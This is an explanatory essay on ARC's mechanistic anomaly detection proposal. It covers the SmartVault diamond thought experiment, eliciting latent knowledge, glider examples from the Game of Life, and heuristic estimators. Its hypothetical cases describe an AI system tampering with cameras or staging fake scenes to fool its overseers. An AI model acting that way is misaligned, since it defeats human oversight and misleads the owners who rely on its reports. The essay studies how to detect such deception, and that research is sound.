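# What counts as "the same reason" for an AI model's output

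## The diamond in the vault and the idea of a normal reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of checking the outputs of AI models. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things. A factory, for example, measures its widgets and holds back any that lie several standard deviations from the average, even if nobody there can define a bad widget. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), used this comparison in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023). He explained that when the product is a model's reasoning, the output can look normal on every measurement people know how to make and still be bad. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore checks the mechanism, meaning how the model's computation produced the output. An output counts as anomalous if the model produced it for a different reason than the one behind its outputs on data its developers trust.

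ARC, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed the idea in 2022. The whole idea depends on the phrase "a different reason", which still has no complete formal definition. ARC's example from the start has been a diamond in a vault.

### A vault, some cameras and a model that predicts them

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that guard a diamond. The actuators work together in ways too complicated for the owner to figure out, so an AI system runs them. The system's central part, the predictor, is a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the cameras would show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

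People can't follow what many of these sequences do. One might bolt a door. Another might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The predicted video can be the same in all of these cases, so anyone who judges by the video will judge them the same. Extra cameras make tampering harder, but they only add more outputs, and a capable enough system could fool all of them at once. Christiano and his coauthors also dislike that the owner must keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

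The predictor's computation has to treat these cases differently, though, because it can't correctly predict what a tampered camera will show without accounting for the tampering. Information that the model uses internally but that doesn't appear in its output is called latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report it. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as a model that honestly answers straightforward questions when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

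Developers could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", using simple scenes for which people can supply the answers. Christiano and colleagues explain why there is little reason to expect the reporter to stay right in complicated scenes. It might learn to read the predictor's internal state and translate it into human terms (the "direct translator"), or it might learn to work out what a person would conclude from watching the video (the "human simulator"). The two give identical answers on every scene that people label correctly, so the training data can't favor the honest translator. If a person labels a scene wrongly, the data favor the simulator. The two give different answers when the tampering is too good for people to notice, which is exactly when the owner needs the reporter.

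An appendix to the 2021 report sketches a different approach, which is to examine why a model's answers are consistent with one another. ARC was more excited about this idea than about any other it had, but admitted that it was vague. A year later, nearly all of ARC's work on the problem followed this approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, by ARC's founder Paul Christiano, describes roughly the following method. Researchers start with cases in which the diamond certainly stayed in the vault, and work out why the model predicts a diamond on camera in those cases. They call this the normal reason. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, they check whether it does so for the normal reason. Nobody has to ask the model a question, so the method doesn't depend on a reporter that might be untrustworthy.

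### Two ways to explain a prediction

A prediction that the diamond will appear on camera is a very specific pattern across millions of pixels. Cameras at different angles have to agree, and the diamond has to keep its position and shape from frame to frame. Random numbers would almost never form this pattern, so there should be some explanation for why the model's numbers do.

Christiano distinguishes two kinds of explanation for the pattern in the model's output. A teleological explanation is based on the model's history. Its developers trained it to match reality, and in reality a diamond in a vault keeps turning up on camera. A mechanistic explanation leaves out that history and uses only the model's weights, the numbers that training settled on, to explain why this particular computation produces the pattern on inputs of this kind. Christiano thinks there should always be a mechanistic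 explanation because the weights "screen off" the training process, meaning that two models with the same weights compute the same thing whatever their histories.

Only the mechanistic explanation can serve as a standard for new outputs. Suppose a thief hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the model correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond. The explanation from training is that the developers trained the model to match what cameras show, which fits this prediction just as well as one made when the diamond is in the vault. A mechanistic explanation has parts, and a part can be present when the diamond is there but missing when the camera shows only a picture.

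In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025), who worked at ARC until January 2025, uses "teleological" in another sense, for explanations that appeal to somebody's goals. For example, there will be food in the shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. Matolcsi finds much the same problem with these explanations. If the whole explanation of the camera image is that a competent AI has the goal of keeping a diamond on camera, it fits honest protection and tampering equally well.

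Mechanistic explanations differ from model to model. A crude predictor might have objects, including the diamond, built in as basic items with stable properties. A sophisticated one might simulate atoms and light, so that the permanence of objects follows from the physics in a complicated way. The explanation also depends on the inputs. If half the scenes contained a thief, the same weights might produce the same pictures through a different mechanism.

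### Why the explanation is not a proof

Ideally the explanation would be a proof that, given these weights and inputs, a diamond present at one moment is very likely present at the next. ARC doesn't expect anyone to find such a proof for a predictor that works like a physics simulation. The proof would have to rule out every correlation or coincidence that could make the conclusion false, and there are far too many of these possibilities in a large computation.

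People often reach good conclusions without proofs, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies how they do it. In one example, 15 perfectly elastic balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction, and the problem is to estimate the chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds. Calculating the exact joint distribution of all the balls is infeasible, but treating them as independent makes the problem easy. After 20 seconds each ball has an almost exactly 50% chance of being on either half, so the chance that most are on the left is also almost exactly 50%. This shortcut relies on the presumption of independence, which means that when you have probability estimates for two events and know nothing about how they are related, you assume they are unrelated and multiply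 the estimates, but stay ready to revise the result.

Their example of revision is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, there would be about N/ln²N such pairs below N. This estimate needs revising because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the corrections known in 2022 raise the original estimate by about 30%. The same first guess fails completely for x and x + 1, since one of them is always even.

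A heuristic explanation, written π, is an argument from a model's weights and input distribution to a behavior. It is weaker than a proof, and a new consideration can overturn it. Unlike a statistical summary, it has intermediate steps, which can hold in one case and fail in another. A thousand videos in which the diamond stayed on camera are decent evidence about the next video, but they contain no such steps.

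A program that takes in a quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best estimate would make such arguments formal. Christiano and colleagues call this program a heuristic estimator. They list six properties it should have, and in 2022 they knew of no program with all six. ARC has also named causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research, as another notion of explanation that might work.

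### The proposal in general form

Suppose somebody has solved this. Under the proposal, the developers first find an explanation π for the model's behavior on the trusted data, the inputs on which they are confident that its good-looking outputs are good. They then take a new input on which the model predicts a diamond on camera and test whether π captures that prediction. An explanation captures an instance of a behavior if the steps it relies on hold in that instance and yield the behavior.

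None of this is particular to diamonds. ARC starts the general version with a function f that takes an input and returns a number. The function combines the model with some property of its output, such as how likely the model makes it that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted data, D, the value of f varies around its average, E[f]. Now a new input arrives, x\*, and the developers look at the difference

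f(x\*) − E[f].

The question is how much of f's value on a new input comes from the normal reasons, which explain why f varies on the trusted data D, and how much comes from something new. Suppose f averages 0.7 on the trusted data and is 0.95 on the new input. The extra 0.25 might come entirely from things that also raise f on the trusted data, such as a heavier door. It might come entirely from a picture in front of the lens, or partly from each. The value is 0.95 in every case, so nobody can tell from it alone which explanation is right.

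The target is abnormal processing, whether or not the input is strange, since a model can process an innocuous example from D abnormally or a bizarre input normally. Xu gave Filan the example of a model that has learned to add two numbers and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If the model adds them with the same algorithm, Xu doesn't want an alarm.

### Three robberies

Christiano tests the idea on three robberies, assuming a predictor that works like a physics simulation. The normal reason the picture doesn't change is that the diamond's atoms sit in a potential well (a kind of valley in energy) deep enough that small disturbances don't shift them. Their arrangement stays the same, so light reflects off the diamond in the same way from one frame to the next, and the cameras pick up that light.

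In one robbery, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The fake reflects light in essentially the same way, and the cameras work properly. But π relies on light reflecting, at both moments, off an arrangement of atoms that stayed roughly the same. The swap changed that arrangement, so this step of π fails and the fake is an anomaly. The picture is continuous because the thief studied the diamond's appearance and built the fake to match.

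In another robbery, the thief tampers with the cameras but not with the optics of the diamond. The explanation then fails at the end, because the cameras no longer pick up light from the diamond. π would fail even if the thief tampered with the cameras but then lost their nerve and left the diamond where it was, because the test checks the reason for the picture and doesn't directly show where the diamond is.

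In the hardest robbery, the thief swaps the diamond for a replica that matches it down to the position of each atom. Light reflects off the replica in the same way, and the cameras record it faithfully. ARC still concludes that π doesn't apply, because the usual reason for the stability is missing. Normally the arrangement of atoms persists because the well is deep enough to withstand small fluctuations. Here, somebody carefully engineered a giant disturbance so that everything would end up where it began.

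I find nothing wrong with that verdict,

 a reader might say, except that it depends on where π stops. That is right. If π contained only the claim that the atoms are in the same arrangement in both frames, the replica would pass, because the claim is true. The replica fails only if π also includes why the arrangement persists. The fake is sensitive to the same choice. Under a cruder π, in which some object in the vault reflects light like a diamond in every frame, the fake would pass too. So each verdict presupposes a grain, meaning how finely π divides into separate mechanisms and how far back along the chain of causes it reaches.

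ARC's Christiano finds it plausible to turn the test into a definition, so that a robber's action counts as "not stealing the diamond" if the diamond goes on appearing on camera for the normal reason. This can seem pedantic when the robber leaves a perfect replica, since the owner has arguably lost very little. In a similar case from the 2021 report, somebody removes a chair at 7:05 and replaces it with an identical-looking one. For Christiano and colleagues, the important point is that it would be plainly wrong to explain the chair's appearance by saying that nothing happened to it. They don't much care whether it counts as the same chair.

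The diamond example stands in for a concern about people. An AI system might make humans look safe on camera by using moving pictures, automata, or trained actors. Each of these could have looked like almost anything, and looks like ordinary life only because someone worked hard to make it so. This seems to be the best argument for caring about the reason behind an appearance, because a good appearance that someone has to keep working to produce is no longer evidence of what it normally indicates.

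All the steps of π describe the model's computation, and they concern the real vault only insofar as the model represents it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a deliberately simple picture of what this could mean. Suppose researchers find a single neuron that tracks whether a person is in front of the camera. It is active when one would expect a person there, and its activity leads the model to predict a face. If the model makes a new prediction of a face while that neuron is inactive, the prediction came about in some other way. ARC doesn't expect real models to be so simple. And if nothing inside the model differs between a real face and a tampered camera, no explanation drawn from the model can distinguish the two cases.

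### What has to be true for this to work

The proposal needs clean trusted data. Whenever the diamond appears on camera in D, it must really be there, or an unnoticed fake becomes part of the normal reason. Developers could use only scenes they can check, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. Xu told Filan that he wants to assume a clean set. Even with a clean set, the model may give tampering a small probability on those inputs, and the best π would then include tampering among its mechanisms. ARC's answer is a rule for dropping minor mechanisms. Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, thinks it is probably impossible to collect data that are diverse enough and still free of misbehavior by the AI.

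The other assumptions are that someone can find π and that "accounts for" has a definition. ARC splits the work on them into three tasks:

- formalize heuristic explanations;
- find explanations of important behaviors that are specific enough;
- check whether a single instance of a behavior happens because of a given explanation.

ARC considers finding explanations the main technical risk. It hopes to search for an explanation π while the model trains, using no more compute than it takes to find and run the model. In late 2022, ARC had neither a strong argument that this is always possible nor a convincing counterexample.

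Matolcsi raises a more basic worry that some behaviors have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did, and the weights contain no deeper reason. If researchers can accept that as a brute fact, it is unclear what stops them from accepting "the model behaves nicely when asked" as another. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organization now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about data from outside it. This standard is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, and it makes finding explanations a more ambitious task.

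π explains why the model often predicts a diamond on camera, so we must check separately whether it accounts for a single new output. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss, a measure of error, moves on the new input and on trusted examples. If the losses move together, they take the new output to share a mechanism with the trusted ones. This provides a numerical measure of "accounts for" without needing π, but it can't identify the step that failed.

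In December 2022 ARC expected significant progress within six months on formalizing explanations and on checking instances. By mid-2026 nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which a researcher at ARC wrote in a personal capacity. ARC has mostly set this work aside for now while it tries to understand why models get low loss. Without a definition, researchers can still study worlds so small that a person can see the explanation directly. ARC suggested several of these in 2022.

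## Gliders in the Game of Life: turning an explanation into a test

The Game of Life is one of these small worlds. The mathematician John Conway devised it, and *Scientific American* introduced it to the public in 1970. Someone fills in a starting pattern on an infinite grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, and fixed rules determine everything after that. At each timestep, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive.

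Some patterns move across the grid under these rules. The most common is the glider, five live cells in a three-by-three block. According to ConwayLife's *Glider*, a page on an enthusiasts' wiki, the glider cycles through four phases, returning to its original shape after four timesteps, one cell further along a diagonal. The rules contain no term for gliders, just as the laws of physics contain no term for diamonds, so a model can simulate gliders perfectly without any part that represents "glider".

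### Two sensors and a surprising number

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes imaginary scientists who can't see the grid and don't know its rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. A sensor fires at a timestep if its cell is alive.

Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If the two were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 timesteps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists find that it happens on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. ARC, which made up these rates for illustration, calls the event an A-B pattern. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B, and they name it a glider without knowing what it looks like. (The delay fits, since 25 cells at four timesteps per cell is 100 timesteps.)

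They then train a model on their sensor records. It turns a random string of bits into 1,000 timesteps of readings from both sensors, with A-B patterns as frequent as in the real records. For simplicity, ARC assumes that the model works just as the world does. It uses the random bits to fill a large grid in which 10% of the cells are alive, runs the rules for 1,000 timesteps, and outputs what happened at A and B. The scientists now want to explain a fact about a computation, which is that this program produces A-B patterns a hundred times as often as chance would.

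### Building the explanation

The crudest argument treats all the cells as independent. Each cell starts alive with probability 10%. Multiplying out the probabilities for a cell and its eight neighbors gives about 5% for the next timestep, which is correct because the cells start out independent. Repeating the calculation gives about 0.75% for the step after that, which is much too low because neighboring cells are by then strongly correlated. If you keep repeating it, the predicted density falls to almost zero within a few more steps.

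Real grids don't empty out like this, because groups of live cells settle into stable debris called ash. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Randall Beer simulated random grids and found that the share of live cells levels off at about 2.9% for starting densities between 15% and 60%.

For A-B patterns, though, the wrong density matters less than the assumption of independence. If all cells are independent, then so are A and B, so the argument predicts A-B patterns only at the chance rate and explains none of the excess.

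ARC therefore adds a sequence of events that would produce an A-B pattern:

1. The random starting grid happens to contain the five cells of a glider. ARC puts the chance of this at about 0.004% per cell.
2. Nothing gets in the glider's way. The crude argument makes this likely, since it predicts that nearly everything else dies.
3. If the glider is on the diagonal through A and B, applying the rules shows that it passes through A and then, 100 timesteps later, through B.

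From this ARC concludes that A-B patterns should occur on about 0.004% of timesteps, which is forty times the chance rate.

The figure of 0.004% is higher than a simple calculation suggests. One exact glider pattern needs five particular cells alive and the other four cells of its block dead, which has probability

0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0007%.

ARC doesn't show how it got 0.004%, but the figure is exactly 4 × 0.1⁵, which is the result of counting four patterns and ignoring the requirement that some cells be dead. Four is the right number of patterns for gliders heading in one direction, since a glider can start in any of its four phases. It also agrees with Beer, who counts 16 glider configurations across the four diagonal directions. Requiring the four dead cells in each block lowers the total to about 0.0026%. Beer also requires some of the surrounding cells to be dead, for 17 dead cells in all,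 which lowers the total to about 0.0007%. This matches the figure for a single block only by coincidence. ARC's number is best read as a generous estimate of how often a glider is present at the start. ARC also uses this rate per cell, unchanged, as a rate per timestep, which is another approximation.

Even on the generous estimate, the glider argument explains only 0.004 of the 0.0099 percentage points by which the observed rate exceeds chance, or about 40%. ARC points out that the argument leaves out gliders that form later, and Beer's simulations suggest that most gliders do. Almost all the gliders in a random starting grid run into their surroundings and are gone after one timestep, and almost all the gliders present at that point are new. For starting densities between 20% and 60%, the number of gliders keeps rising until about timestep 60. An argument that begins with a glider in the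 starting grid therefore describes an unusual way for a glider to form.

### Was that a glider?

Now the scientists get a new run in which B fires 100 timesteps after A, and they want to know whether a glider caused it. They could read the explanation, realize that a glider is a certain pattern of five cells, and look for that pattern. ARC doesn't want to depend on this, because it isn't clear that anybody could understand an explanation of a model with trillions of weights that well. It wants a procedure that a computer could carry out without anyone understanding the explanation.

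The explanation has the form "often X and Y happen, and this leads to an A-B pattern", where X is "the five cells of a glider appear" and Y is "nothing gets in the way". Both are claims about the grid inside the model, so the scientists can test a particular A-B pattern by checking whether X and Y happened in the grid from that run. If both did, the explanation captures the pattern; otherwise, the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause.

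Suppose that in one run a glider starts 30 cells up the diagonal from A with a clear path ahead. A fires at about timestep 120, and B fires 100 timesteps later. In another run, a bit of debris flickers on at A at the same timestep, and an unrelated bit flickers on at B 100 timesteps later. The sensor readings can be identical in the two runs, but X is true only in the first. The scientists can find this out without knowing that X describes the object they have been calling a glider.

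The verdict depends on how they word X. Suppose two pieces of debris collide at timestep 50 and produce a glider, which travels from A to B in the ordinary way. If X is the claim that the *starting grid* contains a glider, then X is false and this glider fails the test. Given Beer's finding, most gliders would fail it. If X is the claim that a glider forms at any time before A fires, this one passes. The gap in the estimate therefore becomes a flaw in the test, because an explanation that accounts for about 40% of the excess will miss many of the instances that make up the other 60%.

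X and Y are easy to check because each either happened or didn't. An explanation of a neural network might instead consist of claims about averages and correlations, and it is much less clear what it would mean for a correlation to hold in a single run. ARC therefore asks how much of an instance an argument captures, which allows for partial answers. ARC was tentatively optimistic that this question has a good answer in general, and more confident that it has one for cumulant propagation, a kind of argument that tracks averages, variances and higher-order relationships through a computation. In 2025 Matolcsi wrote in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for detecting anomalies from a set of examples.

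### Gliders, coincidences and acorns

A better explanation would include more than one way for an A-B pattern to come about. ARC gives three, with illustrative rates:

- a glider travels from A to B (0.004% of timesteps);
- A and B both fire by coincidence (0.0001%);
- an acorn appears between A and B, and its growth sets off both sensors with the right delay (0.000001%).

An acorn is a pattern of seven live cells that keeps growing and changing for thousands of timesteps. ARC isn't sure that an acorn can produce an A-B pattern, and includes it as a simple stand-in for a rare mechanism.

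Adding these makes π more accurate but useless as a test for gliders. Since π now covers coincidences and acorns, it also captures the A-B patterns they cause, and the scientists would accept nearly everything. They need some way to pick the gliders out of π, but in a realistic case π would be a long series of deductions about the model, with nothing to mark which ones describe gliders and which describe acorns.

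Coincidences are fairly easy to exclude. The scientists can require π to explain the *correlation* between A and B rather than the number of A-B patterns. Coincidences make up about 1% of the patterns in the scientists' records (0.0001% out of 0.01%), but they contribute nothing to the excess over chance. The scientists can also require π to explain their other observations. For example, A-B patterns are more common when the area around the sensors is quiet, as one would expect if the patterns come from an object that debris can stop.

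This doesn't work for acorns, which do contribute to the correlation. It also doesn't work for a machine that someone builds inside the grid to convince the scientists that a glider went by. Such a machine is like the picture hung in front of the camera. ARC notes that these machines are possible, at least if the sensors are made of cells, and that they account for some vanishingly small part of the correlation.

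So ARC supposes that the scientists have described gliders as specifically as they can, and that gliders now explain 99.99% of the correlation on the trusted data and acorns 0.01%. ARC bases its rule on this remaining difference in how much of the correlation each explains.

### The rule for dropping minor mechanisms

ARC gives the general rule in the appendix to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, starting with the simplest case. Suppose π consists of N separate mechanisms, only one of which operates at a time, and they produce the behavior on the trusted data with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Some of these mechanisms may be bad, such as sensor tampering, and the developers don't know which. But they prepared the data carefully, so they are confident that the bad mechanisms together account for less than a small share ε of the behavior.

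A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in π and drops the rest. ARC calls it "plausibly good" if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted data, that is, if

(sum of p_k over the mechanisms it keeps) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

For each new instance of the behavior, the developers find which of the plausibly good sub-explanations explains the *least* of it. If that one explains little or nothing, they flag the instance.

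The test judges an instance by the explanation that fits it worst because the developers can't tell which of the plausibly good sub-explanations is the right one. One of them consists of exactly the good mechanisms, since dropping all the bad ones worsens the explanation by less than ε. If the worst-fitting candidate accounts for the new instance, the good mechanisms do too. A flag is much weaker evidence. It shows only that some candidate fails to explain the instance, and that candidate may have dropped a good mechanism. ARC therefore labels a flagged pattern "possibly-not-a-glider".

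In an example with invented percentages, gliders that form after the start explain 90% of the correlation between A and B on the trusted data, gliders already in the starting grid explain 9.99%, and acorns explain 0.01%. The developers set ε at 0.1%, so a plausibly good sub-explanation has to explain at least 99.9% of the correlation.

| Mechanisms kept | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
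| Later gliders, starting gliders, acorns | 100% | Yes |
| Later gliders, starting gliders | 99.99% | Yes |
| Later gliders, acorns | 90.01% | No |
| Later gliders only | 90% | No |
| Starting gliders, acorns | 10% | No |
| Starting gliders only | 9.99% | No |
| Acorns only | 0.01% | No |

Only two of these sub-explanations qualify, and both include the two kinds of glider. If a glider of either kind causes a new A-B pattern, both sub-explanations explain the whole pattern, so the developers let it through. If an acorn causes the pattern, the sub-explanation without acorns explains none of it. The developers therefore flag the pattern, even though the full π explains it.

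When the mechanisms are separate, as they are here, a shortcut is to remove the one behind the new instance and check whether the others still explain 1 − ε of the behavior on the trusted data. They will if the removed mechanism's share was ε or less, and in that case we flag the instance. Starting gliders, at 9.99%, are a hundred times more common than this limit allows, while acorns are ten times rarer than it requires.

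Mark Xu explained the same idea to Filan in terms of assumptions. Suppose you had assumed throughout training that some event never happens, and had lost one part in a thousand of your ability to predict the model. If the same assumption makes you lose all of that ability on one particular input, Xu thinks you should be suspicious of that input. Leaving acorns out of π amounts to assuming that acorns never happen, which reduces your ability to predict the model by one part in ten thousand on the trusted data and eliminates it on the acorn.

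The result depends on ε. If the developers set it at 0.005%, they can't drop acorns, because the remaining 99.99% falls short of 99.995%, so the test doesn't flag the acorn. If they set it at 10%, later gliders are enough by themselves, and the test flags every glider from the starting grid. So ε has to be larger than the combined share of all the bad mechanisms and smaller than the share of each good one. ARC says to pick an ε larger than the probability of tampering and other bad explanations on the trusted data, which satisfies the lower limit. The upper limit depends on how fine-grained π is, because splitting a good mechanism finely enough, for instance by adding irrelevant facts, can push every piece of it below ε.

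The rule also needs a nearly complete π. The three-step argument, with its 0.004%, explains about 40% of the excess, so nothing built from its parts could explain 99.9% of the correlation the scientists observe. They therefore can't start using the test with a rough explanation and improve the explanation as they go.

### The simplest explanation as an alternative

ARC originally hoped for a less elaborate test. The developers would look for the *simplest* argument that explains most of the behavior on the trusted data, then check whether that one argument captures the new instance. This gives the same answer in the glider example. Covering acorns makes the argument longer and gains only 0.01%, so the simplest argument that reaches 99.9% leaves them out, and an acorn fails the test.

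But this relies on the bad mechanism taking extra words to describe. If the shortest argument were a general one about activity spreading along the diagonal that covered both gliders and acorns, acorns would pass, however rare they were. ARC thinks that looking for the simplest argument works better than the other ways it had considered of steering a reporter toward honest answers, but it doesn't think this always works, so it moved on to searching for an argument that leaves out the new instance. Under that approach, even a longer argument raises a flag if it explains the trusted data without covering acorns.

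One advantage of simplicity is that a preference for short arguments would rule out those padded with irrelevant conditions, whereas a search for *any* argument that excludes the new instance encourages such padding. ARC thinks simplicity might solve this problem, but has chosen to look instead for a restriction on which sub-explanations count.

### Two gliders, and a glider that breaks up

ARC has also said how it expects the method to classify some awkward A-B patterns, if it can be made to work at all. In one of them, a glider passes through A and a different glider passes through B 100 timesteps later. ARC classifies this as "not a glider" even though the timing is right, because the explanation requires a single glider to travel from A to B. The glider at A either hit something on the way or was crossing A in another direction, and the matching timing is a coincidence of the kind that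 contributes nothing to the correlation.

ARC proposed this case as an experiment. The grid is 100 cells by 100, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75), so a glider takes 200 timesteps to get from one to the other. An agent can insert gliders at the edge of the grid, and a model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting grid and the agent's insertions. In every training example in which the second sensor fires 200 timesteps after the first, a single glider passed through both. The agent can fake this by sending two gliders, one to each sensor. A method that distinguishes the real trip from the fake could be used to choose actions that clear the debris between the sensors and send one glider through. ARC expected that training a classifier would be enough in a world this easy. It thought mechanistic anomaly detection would be harder, but also fairly likely to carry over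 to more difficult cases.

In another of ARC's cases, a glider passes through A and runs into debris, and a new glider immediately forms nearby and heads for B. ARC classifies this as "not a glider" too. π relies on the rules carrying a glider forward through empty space, as they normally do. Here that step fails, and a glider reaches B only because the collision happened to produce a new one. The glider at B being a different object from the one at A can't be the whole reason for the classification, because nothing in the Game of Life ever moves. Cells only switch on and off, so even an undisturbed glider is a fresh set of live cells every few timesteps.

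Beer had to answer the same question to count how many gliders survive, and chose a looser criterion. Beer treats gliders at consecutive timesteps as the same glider if the later one lies entirely within the region the earlier one could have influenced. A glider can therefore survive some disturbances by this criterion, whereas in ARC's explanation it meets no debris. Both criteria are reasonable for their purposes, and neither follows from the rules of the Game of Life.

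The hardest case is a glider that hits a piece of debris, starts to fall apart, and then hits a second piece that puts it back together in time to reach B on schedule. ARC says this is "probably not a glider". A thorough π might well include such recoveries, but they would almost certainly be separable from the part about meeting no debris, so the answer depends on how common they are. With ε at 0.1%, a type of recovery that accounts for 0.05% of the correlation on the trusted data can be dropped, and a new instance of it is flagged. If it accounted for 0.2%, it would count as one of the normal ways for a glider to travel. ARC doesn't expect any one type of crash to be that common, but allows that many different crashes might let gliders survive without delay for some shared, systematic reason. Then π could treat them all as one mechanism, which might be too common to drop.

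## A product of two signals: calculating what an explanation accounts for

In the glider example, a person decided which probabilities to multiply and arrived at 0.004%. For computers to test explanations that nobody has read, a program has to do this instead. ARC wants the heuristic estimator to be that program, and writes G(Y | π) for the estimator's best guess at the value of a mathematical expression Y, given one or more arguments π.

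### Twenty digits

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a simple sum to illustrate how they would like G to behave. Let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of 101 through 120. Someone who hasn't computed the roots has no reason to favor one digit over another, so the best guess for each is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. With no arguments, then, G should return 20 × 4.5 = 90.

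Now add π₁₀₁, a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5. One of the twenty guesses becomes a known value and the others stay as they were:

G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5.

The sixth digit of √102 is 4, and proving this brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is correct.

Y has a definite value, but G should return the guess of a person who has done exactly the computations in π. For the expression 2, G should return 2, but for 2 × 2 it need not return 4 unless π contains the multiplication. Without this limit, G would be an ordinary calculator, and nobody could learn from its answers which facts a result depends on.

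The six properties that Christiano and colleagues wanted in 2022 are mostly what one would ask of any average. G should return constants unchanged. It should be linear, so that the estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y. It should respect proofs: anyone who can prove that X is never negative should be able to turn the proof into an argument after which the estimate is never negative either. Irrelevant arguments should make no difference, nor should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. The remaining property is the presumption of independence, which becomes an equation for cases where π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related:

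G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

Christiano and colleagues deliberately don't require that more arguments always bring the estimate closer to the truth. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and those nine add up to 60. Given proofs for just those nine, G estimates 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, which is much further from the true sum of 78 than the 90 it gives with no information, even though all nine proofs are valid. Whoever chooses the arguments can therefore skew the estimate, and Christiano and colleagues found cases where letting two opponents take turns choosing doesn't help. They regard G's output as a reasonable belief only if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments.

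The six properties also don't determine G uniquely. For simple logic circuits, a known algorithm is linear and respects proofs, but uninformative arguments change its estimates. The 2024 paper therefore looks for a further property, based on the idea that G should not be able to predict its own errors. After π₁₀₁, for example, G returns 90.5, so its estimate of what it will return after π₁₀₂ should also be 90.5. If that estimate were different, G should have returned it already. This property is easy to write as an equation, but a program could satisfy the equation by treating it as a special case. Because the equation contains G's own code, it also constrains little of what G does with simple inputs.

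Christiano, Hilton and colleagues then tried requiring G's errors to average to zero over a large set of problems. One of their test cases is the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that each take one entry from every row and every column. It is extremely hard to compute, but there are three quick estimates, each with its own presumption of independence. Linear regression merges the three into one estimate whose errors average to zero. But the merged estimate is negative for a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. They knew of no natural fix and concluded that they had no satisfactory version of the property.

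### Means, covariances and cumulants

ARC does have estimators that can be run for some narrow problems, such as finding the average output of a calculation that only adds and multiplies, when its inputs are independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve).

Here is a small example, made up as an illustration. Two sensors pick up the same signal z, each with some noise of its own, a and b, and a program multiplies the two readings:

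f = (z + a)(z + b).

The three inputs are independent, and each has mean 0. The signal has variance 1 and each noise has variance 0.01, so the noise is typically a tenth the size of the signal.

The crudest method, mean propagation, goes through the calculation step by step and keeps only an estimate of each quantity's average. It adds the averages for a sum, which is always right, and multiplies them for a product, which is right only if the two factors are uncorrelated. Both readings average 0, so mean propagation gives 0 for f. The true average is 1, because both readings contain z, so their product contains z², which averages 1. ARC's crude argument about the Game of Life, which treated all cells as independent, went wrong in much the same way.

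Covariance propagation also keeps track of how much each quantity varies and how each pair varies together. The average of a product XY is exactly E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), where Cov(X, Y) is the covariance of the pair. The two readings have covariance 1, so the method gives 0 + 1 = 1, the right answer. It also gives the variance of f. For two Gaussian quantities that average 0, the variance of the product is the covariance squared plus the product of the two variances, here

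1² + 1.01 × 1.01 = 2.0201.

This is exact because the readings are Gaussian. But f isn't Gaussian, so if the program went on to multiply f by something else, the method would give only an estimate. It would treat everything as jointly Gaussian, which Christiano and colleagues defend as the assumption that adds the least information beyond the covariances.

Cumulants extend this to groups of three or more. The cumulant of one quantity is its average, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three quantities it is whatever remains of the three-way average after subtracting what the averages and pairs already imply:

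κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order and sets the rest to zero. This extends the presumption of independence to groups of quantities. For example, we assume there is no four-way interaction unless someone has pointed one out. Stopping at pairs gives covariance propagation, which omits nothing for Gaussian quantities because all their cumulants from the third order on are zero.

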